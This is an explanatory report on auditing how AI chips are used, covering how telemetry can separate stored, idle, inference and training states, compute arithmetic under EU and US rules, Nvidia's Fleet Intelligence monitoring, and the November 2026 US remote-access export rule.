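# Auditing how AI chips are used: telling idle stock from training runs by telemetry

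## What a usage audit is for

A usage audit of AI chips checks what the chips are doing, not how many there are or where they are. The chips might be stored in a warehouse, installed but switched off, switched on but idle, running a finished model to answer people's questions, or training a new one. The difference matters because several laws and proposed treaties apply to only some of these activities. One way to find out is to use measurements the chips constantly take of themselves, such as how much power they draw and how much of their memory is full.

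### The machines and the work they do

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly enormous numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, originally designed for computer graphics) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). A server is a single computer, and one built for AI usually holds several AI chips, often eight. Servers joined by a fast network make up a cluster. A data centre houses one or more clusters and supplies their power, cooling and connections. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as an example of what a leading developer uses to train a model.

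A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training is computation that changes the weights. The chips run examples through the model (the forward pass), measure how far the output is from the desired one, work backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjust the weights slightly. A large training run repeats these steps thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. Fine-tuning also counts as training because it changes the weights of an already trained model, using a smaller set of data.

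Inference is computing that runs a finished model without changing its weights. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the chips do only forward passes. Training also needs backward passes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that a backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much computing as reading it. This is one physical reason to hope that training can be detected in a chip's measurements.

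The unit for counting all this is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The EU's AI Act has a slightly wider definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". To get the total for a training run, multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran and by the FLOP per second that each one actually achieved. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked an example that is handy for scale. Around 60,000 H100s, running for 90 days at 34% of their top speed, perform about 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. That comes to roughly 2 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. (FLOP measures an amount of computing and FLOP per second measures a speed. Laws use both, and it is easy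 to mix them up.)

Telemetry is the stream of readings that a chip or server takes of its own state and sends elsewhere. Each kind of reading, such as power draw, temperature, memory used or share of time active, is called a counter. Data-centre staff collect telemetry mainly to spot failing hardware and keep the service running well. It appeals to auditors because a power reading contains none of the company's models, data or code, so the company could in principle show what its chips were doing without revealing its secrets.

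### Why a count of chips is not enough

A regulator that had a perfect register with the serial number and address of every AI chip in the country could work out the most training that anyone could have done. Heim and colleagues call this the theoretical compute budget. But the register would look the same whether the 60,000 H100s in their example spent 90 days training one model of 10^26 FLOP, training a dozen smaller ones, serving a finished model to paying customers, or waiting for an electricity connection.

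Researchers who design verification schemes therefore treat finding chips and learning how they are used as separate jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out one policy goal of locating AI chips and another of verifying that chips in known places are not doing a large training run. The second goal depends on the first, because a regulator cannot audit a chip it does not know about, but locating a chip does not show how it is used.

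Honest operators also benefit from usage audits. A company that has bought far more chips than it can yet plug in may be truthful when it says that most of them are idle. But a cautious regulator with only a register would have to assume that all of them were running at full capacity.

Even a perfect usage audit could not settle whether a model is being trained for social benefit or criminal misuse. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, observed that the two kinds of training need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. An audit can therefore address only whether the chips are working, whether they are training a model, and how much computing has gone into the training.

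### Where the question comes up

**Export controls.** Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. These controls covered where chips went, so a Chinese company could get around them by renting chips in another country over the internet. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close that route. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. Two details in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) matter for an audit: the threshold applies to linked data centres taken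 together, and the rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after its chips have arrived.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or posts for social media users. Two racks of identical chips in the same building can therefore be treated differently under the law, depending on who uses them and for what. Telling training from inference matters less here, since the stated concern behind the rule is both the training and the running of advanced models. An auditor wants to know whether the chips are still where the owner says, how much computing a given customer gets, and whether a workload declared as a recommender really is one. That last distinction is finer than the one between training and inference, and probably harder to draw from power readings. Chip makers have begun to respond. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence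 Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its monitoring tool.

Legislators want to put duties on the developers of the most capable models, preferably before those models cause harm. Training compute is a rough guide to capability, and developers can estimate it in advance because large runs take a lot of planning. National laws therefore set a threshold in FLOP and place duties on the developer of any model trained with more compute than that.

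The best-known example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, is no longer in force. It took effect in October 2023 and required developers to report to the federal government any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A separate clause required anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023).

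A cluster exactly at the hardware reporting threshold, running at 34% of its top speed, would take about 34 days to perform 10^26 operations. The government would therefore have learned from the hardware report that a reportable training run was possible in five weeks, but it would have depended on the developer to say whether one had happened.

President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Its nearest successor, signed in June 2026, asks developers to submit new models for a voluntary review and selects them by their tested cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

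Compute thresholds remain in law elsewhere. California's law of September 2025 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) count towards the total. The EU's threshold is lower. The European Commission's *Article 51* page says the AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

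Both laws count training but not inference. Serving a finished model from a large fleet of chips for a year adds nothing to that model's total, but a few weeks of fine-tuning on a small part of the same fleet does. To check a developer's figure, an auditor would have to separate training from all other use and add it up across months and clusters. For the most part, nobody does this. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither the US order nor the EU's then draft act had developed practical means of spot-checking, and that self-reports may become less reliable as the incentive to obscure them grows.

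**International agreements.** No treaty limits AI training today, but researchers have drafted proposals for one. Typically, these would restrict or prohibit training above some amount of compute but still allow inference, so that everyone could keep using the models they already had. Scher and colleagues proposed such an agreement in 2025. Scher and Thiergart had earlier suggested thinking of the problem as how the United States and China would each verify that the other was complying.

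The audit depends almost entirely on telling training from inference. The agreement would let chips run at full power day and night as long as nobody used them for a forbidden training run, so heavy use alone would not show whether anyone had broken it. Shavit compared this with nuclear power, where the same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how they are configured and how long they run, and where international inspectors have checked the difference for decades.

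The auditor would also be trying to prove that no forbidden run took place. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a data centre would keep a registry of what its chips did, the verifier would confirm as much of it as possible, and the data centre would then argue that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. They thought that confirming the registry with readings such as power draw would likely be difficult, at least against a government with the means and the motive to cheat, though perhaps feasible if the verifier also got temporary access to the code.

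### Customers and owners

How hard an audit is depends a great deal on who might be cheating.

When a customer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider owns the machines and controls the underlying software, while the customer controls only the programs it runs on them. The provider knows from billing how many chips the customer rents and for how many hours, and it usually knows how much power the cluster draws and how much data moves between servers. Heim and colleagues judged that customers would find the billing records very hard or impossible to alter. Customers could distort the other readings by changing how their programs run, but this would probably slow the programs down. A customer who wants to hide a training run therefore has to disguise the work or split it between several providers so that none of them sees all of it. Executive Order 14110 relied on this arrangement when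 it directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers.

An owner who controls the whole machine can disguise the work in all the same ways, but may not need to. The owner also runs the software that collects the readings, and can switch it off, change the readings before they are sent, or send invented ones. No separate company stands between the owner and the records, as one does with a renting customer. Rahman and Tajdari say their detection method works against such an owner only if something in the hardware prevents tampering with the counters and feeding made-up telemetry to the auditor. They add that software alone cannot guarantee either.

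Unfortunately, owners that use their own chips are also the most important case to audit. Some leading AI companies run their own data centres, and others have close partnerships with the few giant firms that do. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape oversight by calling its computing internal use, which seems right legally. In practice, though, the records would be kept by the company being audited or by its business partner.

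Shavit assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will try it only if it can still appear to comply. This makes the auditor's job easier, because an audit can deter such a party without making cheating impossible, as long as getting caught is likely enough that cheating isn't worth the risk.

### Where the idea came from

In March 2023, Shavit, then at Harvard, published the first detailed proposal for verifying compliance with training rules by monitoring chips, and it required much more than telemetry. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. Developers would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check, partly by re-running pieces of the training, that the recorded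 runs had produced the snapshots. Governments would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up a hidden stock of them. This evidence would be strong, but the scheme needs security features that many existing chips lack. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which might be impossible to upgrade or even to find.

A year later, Heim and colleagues asked how much an auditor could learn from data that cloud providers already record. They split the job into workload classification, which identifies the kind of computing a customer is doing, and compute accounting, which estimates the amount. Interviews with six providers suggested that many already collected suitable readings to tune their own services, and the group concluded that providers could likely recognise large-scale training and inference.

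The evidence behind that "likely" was thin. It came mostly from academic experiments in which the researchers ran the workloads themselves on a few types of hardware and nobody was trying to hide anything. One set of classifiers told ten AI model designs apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate could be too high when a mistake results in a false report to a regulator.

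In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari used nine models of Nvidia chip to run training jobs deliberately disguised as other work. A classifier using only basic telemetry caught most of them, though it did much worse on the hardest disguises.

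## How idle stock differs from a data centre in full use

A chip in a box can't be used for disguised training, and a chip with power may still be idle. A chip can be in any of seven states, which differ in what it adds to AI capability now and how soon it could start training.

| State | What it adds to AI capability now | What it still needs in order to train | Rough time until it could train |
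|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed | Nothing | A building with power, cooling and networking, then installation | Months, or more than a year if the building is unfinished |
| Installed but off | Nothing | Electricity, then start-up and testing | Days, once there is power |
| On and idle | Nothing | A job to run | Minutes |
| Reserved but waiting | Nothing at that moment | Missing data, a fix to a stalled job, or a new job | Seconds to hours |
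| Running inference | Serves a finished model to its users | A quiet period or other chips to take over, and a fast enough network | Hours |
| Training | Improves a model | Nothing | None |
| Doing non-AI work | Nothing | The end of the current job | Hours to days |

### From the box to the training run

A boxed chip is the furthest from being used for training. If a hall with power is ready for it, most of the delay comes from delivery, installation and testing. Bryant (2026) notes in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* that Amazon typically buys servers and network equipment "a few months" before a data centre enters service, which is a reasonable guide to how long those steps take.

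If there is no hall, the timeline depends on construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months as a typical build time. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that spending on a building has to begin two years ahead, in a podcast interview summarised in 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026). A finished building also needs electricity. Fortune (2025) described data centres in Santa Clara, California, that stood empty because grid power was not yet available. The developer of one had first applied for planning approval in 2021.

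Most of the setup is already done for a chip that is in its rack but switched off. Often it lacks only electricity, and could probably be training within days of getting it. But an owner may also switch off a chip that has a working supply, and can switch it back on at any time. The chip's own readings can't distinguish these two cases, because a chip without power sends none. An auditor therefore also needs to know why an installed chip is off.

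Once a chip is on, "idle" is harder to define. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded readings every second for 31 days from 756 Nvidia GPUs in a university cluster. They distinguished deep idle, in which no program is loaded on the chip, from execution-idle, in which a job is assigned to the chip and its program is loaded, but the chip is doing almost nothing. One of their chips, an Nvidia L40S, drew about 35 watts in deep idle and about 110 watts, roughly three times as much, in execution-idle.

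In jobs that lasted at least two hours, the chips were actively computing only 61% of the time. They spent 24% in deep idle, often at the start while a large model was downloading, and 15% in execution-idle. These figures come from a university cluster, which is probably run less efficiently than a commercial one, and the researchers do not present them as typical of industry. Still, ordinary training jobs were among those with long pauses, spending 13% of their running time in execution-idle.

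Nvidia reported far less waste on its own research clusters, where it cut idle time from roughly 5.5% to about 1%. It had found jobs that stalled while appearing active, jobs that reserved every chip in a server but used only some of them, and sessions that people had opened and abandoned. But Nvidia counted a job as idle only after an hour without activity, whereas Lei and colleagues counted pauses of five seconds or more, so the same cluster could look efficient by Nvidia's definition and wasteful by theirs. Any rule under which operators declare their idle chips would have to specify the shortest pause that counts as idle.

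Chips running inference are already doing useful work, and some of them can switch to training very quickly. In an early 2025 statement reproduced by the cloud company Atlas Cloud, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said it used all its servers for inference during the busiest hours of the day, then moved some to research and training when demand fell at night. An inspector who looked only at midday would have seen every server running inference.

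Some inference chips would be harder to switch to training. Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange large updates to its weights, while chips that serve a chatbot mostly send short pieces of text to the outside world. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference by giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another but only a very slow link to anything else. The group could answer users' questions efficiently, but it could not usefully join a large training run. Without such a restriction, it seems safest to treat an inference chip as a potential training chip that is currently busy with other work.

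Non-AI work includes simulating the weather or the behaviour of molecules. It adds nothing to AI capability, though it can keep a chip just as busy as training does. The chip becomes available as soon as the simulation finishes or its owner stops it.

### Why operators hold chips they are not using

Over the past two years, large companies have bought expensive processors and left them in warehouses, mostly because they ran out of places to plug them in, so storing unused chips isn't necessarily suspicious.

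In autumn 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's problem was no longer the supply of chips. Microsoft had chips in its inventory that it could not plug in because, as Tom's Hardware quoted him, "I don't have warm shells to plug into". A warm shell is an empty data-centre building that already has the power and water it needs.

Amazon ran into the same problem in 2026. According to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), which cites internal emails obtained by Business Insider, Amazon's cloud division expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300 server racks in August and about $3 billion worth each month after that. Some of its US sites did not have enough power to install and turn on the racks, so the company put equipment in intermediate warehouses. One Amazon team complained in the emails that it had no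 clear forecast for installing it all.

Amazon disputes part of this account. *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed that the company regularly stores finished hardware near its sites, called this normal practice, and denied that the company as a whole lacked a workable plan for installing the racks. Neither side has published the number of chips in storage, but it could be large. Even at a high estimate of $100,000 for each chip and its share of the rack, $5 billion would buy 50,000 chips, though some of August's deliveries presumably went straight into service.

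Late buildings, like late power, can leave chips idle. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) cites a count by the research firm Sightline Climate, which found delays at 26% of the 110 data-centre projects due to open in 2025 and expected them at 30% to 50% of projects in 2026. Chips, transformers, cooling equipment and building permits arrive on different schedules, so an operator that orders each sensibly can still receive chips before it has anywhere to install them.

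Genuine storage of chips may well become more common. Bryant reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that, through 2028, US data-centre developers will lack about a third of the electricity needed to run the chips the bank expects to be sold. Some of that shortfall would presumably lead to cancelled orders rather than stored chips, but an auditor who assumed that every claim of storage was false would often be wrong.

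Hoarding is harder to distinguish from ordinary caution. Amazon used to take ownership of racks only once they reached a data centre. Under a new procedure, Early Rack Receipt, it takes ownership and pays earlier, because scarce hardware might otherwise go to another buyer. This is somewhat at odds with Jassy's statement in the podcast interview that a company can simply hold off buying servers if it turns out not to need them in a new building. Waiting works when servers are easy to get at short notice, but when they are scarce, it may leave a company with a powered hall and no servers to install.

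Operators also have good reasons not to hoard chips. Stored chips tie up money, go out of date and earn no rent. *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, by 龙, reports that an index of short-notice rental prices for Nvidia's B200 chip stood at $6.01 per chip-hour in October 2026, about 40% above its low in January. At that price, an operator that leaves a thousand B200s in a warehouse for one day forgoes about $144,000. An operator with electricity to spare therefore has a strong incentive to use its chips. If it says that it is storing them next to a half-empty hall with a working power supply, the claim deserves much more scrutiny than the same claim from a company still waiting for grid power.

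A smaller reason for idle stock is that operators keep spare chips to replace those that fail. Nvidia lists hardware failure as an infrequent cause of lost capacity in its clusters, so spares could hardly explain a warehouse holding 40% of a fleet.

Older chips may become a larger source of idle stock. Bryant cites a suggestion by the research firm BloombergNEF that operators could remove old chips from existing data centres to free space and power for newer, more efficient ones. The old chips could still train models, and an operator might sell, move or store them.

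### Turning chips into FLOP

To see how much a storage claim matters, an auditor has to convert chips into training compute. The formula is:

compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × average utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform if nothing ever held it up. Utilisation here is the share of that peak that the chip actually achieves. (Monitoring tools report several other quantities under the same name, and putting one of those into the formula gives the wrong answer.)

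The European Commission (2025) uses the same formula in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models. To check whether a model has passed one of the AI Act's thresholds, developers may estimate its training compute by "tracking graphics processing unit ('GPU') usage", which the Commission calls the hardware-based approach. The formula is C = N · L · H · U, where C is the training compute, N is the number of GPUs or other hardware units, L is the duration in seconds, H is the "peak theoretical performance" of each unit and U is "the average percentage of GPU utilisation". If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. If the run uses several kinds of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each kind.

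One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s. The Commission takes the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second and assumes 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The first three numbers come from the developer's records and the chip's specifications. The 50% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. At the 34% in Heim and colleagues' example, the estimate for the same run would be about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

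Under the Commission's guidelines, an estimate has to be, in the developer's best judgement, "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate", and the developer should document its assumptions. The guidelines also offer a second method, which starts from the model instead of the chips. For many large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (essentially the model's weights) × the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens of training would come to 10^26 FLOP. An auditor with both sets of records could compare the two results, but one with only telemetry has to use the hardware formula.

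Even a perfect hardware estimate would not always match the legal total. If a developer uses a model to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the computing that produced the data, although that work is inference. If the developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing behind all 100 counts. But developers need not count model evaluations, failed experiments in generating data, the training of certain helper models, or calculations that the chips repeat during training to save memory. An auditor can't always tell from chip readings what counts, because identical computing can count or not depending on what the developer does with the result.

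### An operator with 20,000 chips

Suppose an operator declares 20,000 AI chips, of which 12,000 are running and 8,000 are in storage. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to that of an H100, and achieves 40% of that when training, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

For the 12,000 running chips, the time needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP is:

12,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second

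10^26 ÷ (4.8 × 10^18) ≈ 20.8 million seconds ≈ 241 days

For all 20,000 it is:

20,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 12.5 million seconds ≈ 145 days

This simplification assumes that every chip works on the same run from start to finish and that utilisation stays at 40% as the run gets bigger. Real runs lose time to failures and may lose efficiency when they spread over more chips.

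If the 8,000 chips are not really in storage, the operator could finish training about 96 days earlier than the auditor thought possible, or train for the full 241 days and use 1.67 × 10^26 FLOP.

More worryingly, it could also keep the two groups apart. The 12,000 declared chips might do nothing but serve customers. All their readings would be genuine, and an auditor who studied them for a year would correctly find no training. Meanwhile, the other 8,000 would be training at 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second, passing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 36 days and reaching 10^26 in 362 days.

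The same problem appears in the chip-hour accounts that Scher and Thiergart propose. At this speed and utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69.4 million chip-hours, and the 8,000 chips provide 70.1 million in a year. If the auditor accepts the storage claim without checking it, the operator can account for every hour of the other 12,000 chips and still do the whole run on the 8,000 it says are in storage.

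A lie of this size would also exceed the Commission's 30% margin. If all 20,000 chips trained a model and the developer reported only the work of 12,000, the true figure would be 67% above the reported one. If only 3,600 of the unreported chips had been working, the true figure would be exactly 30% above it. A developer who deliberately left out those 3,600 would still be breaking the rules, since the estimate has to reflect its best judgement, but an auditor would find it much harder to tell the omission from an honest error.

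A storage claim that is true when the operator makes it can also become false a few months later. Suppose the 12,000 chips start training at once and the other 8,000 join them after 100 days. By then the first group has performed 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and all 20,000 together need another 85 days to finish, so the run ends on about day 185. If the 8,000 are in boxes, their building is at least a year from completion, and the operator has no other site with room for them, the auditor can leave them out of the calculation for this run and plan for 241 days. If they are already in racks beside a working power supply, 145 days is the safer assumption.

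## Who reports chip use today, and what the reports contain

The auditor of the 20,000-chip operator wants evidence that 8,000 chips are in storage and that the other 12,000 are only serving customers. The evidence it can get depends on who has power over the operator. Nvidia can make monitoring a condition of selling chips, and the US government can attach obligations to an export licence. A cloud provider can check the records of the machines it rents out. Nvidia's system comes closest to giving an outsider regular chip readings, although Nvidia built it to help customers keep their machines running.

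### What Nvidia's monitoring service collects

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's free monitoring service for companies that own, run or rent its data-centre GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads the state of the server and its chips, then sends the readings over the internet to a service that Nvidia runs. The customer sees its machines on a dashboard in NGC, Nvidia's online portal for AI software. With eight chips to a server, the operator's 12,000 running chips would need 1,500 agents.

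Nvidia built the agent from existing tools, including its Data Center GPU Manager, which reads the counters on each chip. As Nvidia describes the service, it monitors:

- power draw and temperature
- utilisation, memory bandwidth (how fast data moves in and out of the chip's memory) and the reasons a chip has slowed itself down
- the health of the links between chips
- memory errors and other hardware faults
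- the versions and settings of drivers and firmware

An auditor would want much of this, since a chip that is on but idle should stand out in the power and utilisation readings. Link health is a less certain clue, because a link can be healthy without carrying data. Nvidia's description does not make clear whether the agent also sends traffic volumes, or which measure of utilisation the service uses.

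NVIDIA's *User Interface Guide* describes its view of a company's machines as "near-real-time". The exact interval between updates would matter for an audit, because one reading a minute could miss the pauses of a few seconds that Lei and colleagues counted as idle time.

Customers can set an alert for chips whose utilisation falls below a chosen level. They can also produce reports of past power draw, temperatures, errors and downtime. These functions help a company find expensive idle chips, and the same reports could support its claim to an auditor that the chips were idle. Nvidia separately gathers anonymous fault data from all its users and plans to use it to predict failures.

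The agent can't change anything on the server. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, and a customer can save a sample of the output locally to see exactly what the agent collects.

The service also checks the chips using attestation, a signed statement from hardware about its identity and the software it runs. The agent requests measurements of a chip's firmware and configuration, and the chip signs them using a certificate stored on the device. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with the expected values for that firmware version and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily, or whenever the customer requests it.

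A pass means that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product with an approved configuration. It doesn't show what the chip was computing or whether the accompanying power and utilisation readings are trustworthy.

Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers attestation only on the last two. The H100 is a Hopper chip, so a company with 60,000 H100s could send Nvidia all their readings and get no integrity checks from the service. The service does not support the older A100 or chips from other makers, such as Google's TPUs.

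### From optional software to a condition of supply

Nvidia first described the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". Customers would manage the data themselves and could customise it. Nvidia also said that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The cloud companies Lambda and IREN were among those that tried early versions. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) dates the general release to 13 May 2026.

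On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are companies that buy Nvidia's chips mainly to rent them out, unlike giants such as Amazon and Microsoft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was expected to testify to Congress that week about China's access to the company's chips. Nvidia is also appointing a compliance chief, who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

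Nvidia has little legal power over a cloud company in Singapore, but it can put pressure on one that wants its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. This pressure seems to work. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approved for GPUs.

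Fleet Intelligence already monitors the "more than 100,000" GPUs mentioned in the press coverage, and the figure does not include those that the new requirement will add. One leading developer might use about that many chips to train a model. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

The requirement also leaves out the operators that matter most for training thresholds. If the 20,000-chip operator were a neocloud in Malaysia, it would have to use the tool, but an AI developer with as many chips in its own Texas data centre would not have to, even if it were training the world's most capable model.

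### Location or workload?

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tracking system uses server telemetry and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. Nvidia presents the requirement as a way to verify the location and identity of its products to catch smuggled chips. It will also keep sending people to customers' sites to check chips after delivery.

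The purposes Nvidia has given do not include telling training from inference. But the agent already collects power, utilisation and memory readings, so classifying workloads would probably take new analysis more than new equipment. Someone would also have to decide which readings a neocloud must send. Nvidia offered the original service as customisable, and it could presumably accept far fewer readings for a location check than a usage audit needs.

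The readings go to Nvidia, so a government auditor would have to get them from Nvidia or from the operator. The dashboard covers only enrolled servers. If the 20,000-chip operator installs agents on 1,500 servers, the dashboard shows 12,000 chips, whether the other 8,000 are in boxes or are training a model on servers without agents. Nvidia could notice the gap by comparing the dashboard with its sales records, but it would need another way to find out where the missing chips were.

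### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US government's powers over chips abroad come mainly from export law, which was written for shipments. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power over the internet did not fall under its export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that this is why Chinese companies could rent chips abroad.

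The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that exemption for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The licence requirement applies when a data centre provides them with a "significant" volume of computing power, which Morrison Foerster puts at a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, summed over all the chips involved.

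TPP is a rating that US export rules use for a chip's speed. To calculate it, take the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiply it by the number of bits in each number it works with. The invented operator's chips perform 1,000 trillion operations per second, and if that is their speed on 16-bit numbers:

TPP per chip = 1,000 × 16 = 16,000

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

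An H100 has nearly the same rating, so the threshold comes to about 760 H100s. The operator could cross it by renting 94 of its 1,500 running servers to one Chinese company. Newer chips have higher ratings, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold.

The threshold is based on the computing capacity a customer can access, not on how much of it the customer uses. A Chinese customer with access to 1,000 of the operator's chips exceeds it even if the chips sit idle. A customer with 750 could train a model day and night without exceeding it, and at 40% of peak speed its chips would perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second and reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 386 days. This may be a sensible choice for export control, since a provider can count the chips it rents out far more easily than the operations they perform. But an operator could comply fully without knowing whether its customers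 were training anything.

Capacity is also hard to determine when customers share chips. Suppose a customer uses 1,500 chips for half of each day. Its average use, 750 chips, is at the threshold, but its peak is twice that. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on how the Bureau adds up capacity, and that those with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

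The rule does impose some duties that depend on what happens after a chip arrives:

- Data centres must investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them.
- If a data centre starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies later on, its owner, its operator or whoever else is making the transfer needs a licence.
- Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".

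To meet these duties, an operator needs an up-to-date record of how much capacity each customer can access. If it relies on the exemption for commercial recommender systems, it also needs some basis for believing the customer is running one. Deliberately avoiding the facts is risky, because US export law treats it as a form of knowledge. The duties that the Bureau of Industry and Security sets out in its introduction to the rule do not include sending the bureau power or utilisation readings.

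The reporting requirement it does mention concerns shipments to five countries where the Bureau sees a high risk of smuggling: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipping advanced chips there now requires a licence. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if certain reports are made, and Morrison Foerster notes that whoever exports or transfers the chips must make them. Such reports could help an auditor build a register of chips, but they would come from the supplier, who may not know what the chips are used for once they are running.

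The Bureau will consider applications to serve Chinese customers case by case. US export licences can carry conditions, so it could require monthly utilisation figures for each customer. This seems the easiest way to get usage reports without a new law, but it would reach only operators that need a licence.

The EU's AI Act requires a report based on actual chip use. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 FLOP condition, or of learning that it will. But the report covers only the total compute for one model, and the developer calculates that total itself.

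### Approved data centres under earlier US rules

In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created Data Center Validated End User status for foreign data centres it considered trustworthy. An approved data centre could receive chips under one general authorisation instead of a separate licence for each export.

In return, an approved company let the US government examine its business more closely. Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight* describes a review by the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The host country's government might also have to give security assurances and agree to help with on-site compliance reviews. Approved companies owed the Bureau periodic reports.

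For an audit of idle stock, the visits may be more useful than the reports. An inspector can open a box and read the serial number of a chip that has no power, which a software agent cannot do. But a visit shows only what the chips are doing that day, and their use can change quickly. DeepSeek, for example, moves servers from inference to training at night.

Someone also has to be responsible for the reports. In its guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that separate companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips and use them, and it tells the chip owner to apply. That makes sense for tracking hardware, but the owner may know less about the workload than the company using the chips.

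The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, expanded the scheme in January 2025. It added limits on how much computing power a company or country could import, again measured by capacity (TPP). The US government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds most of it.

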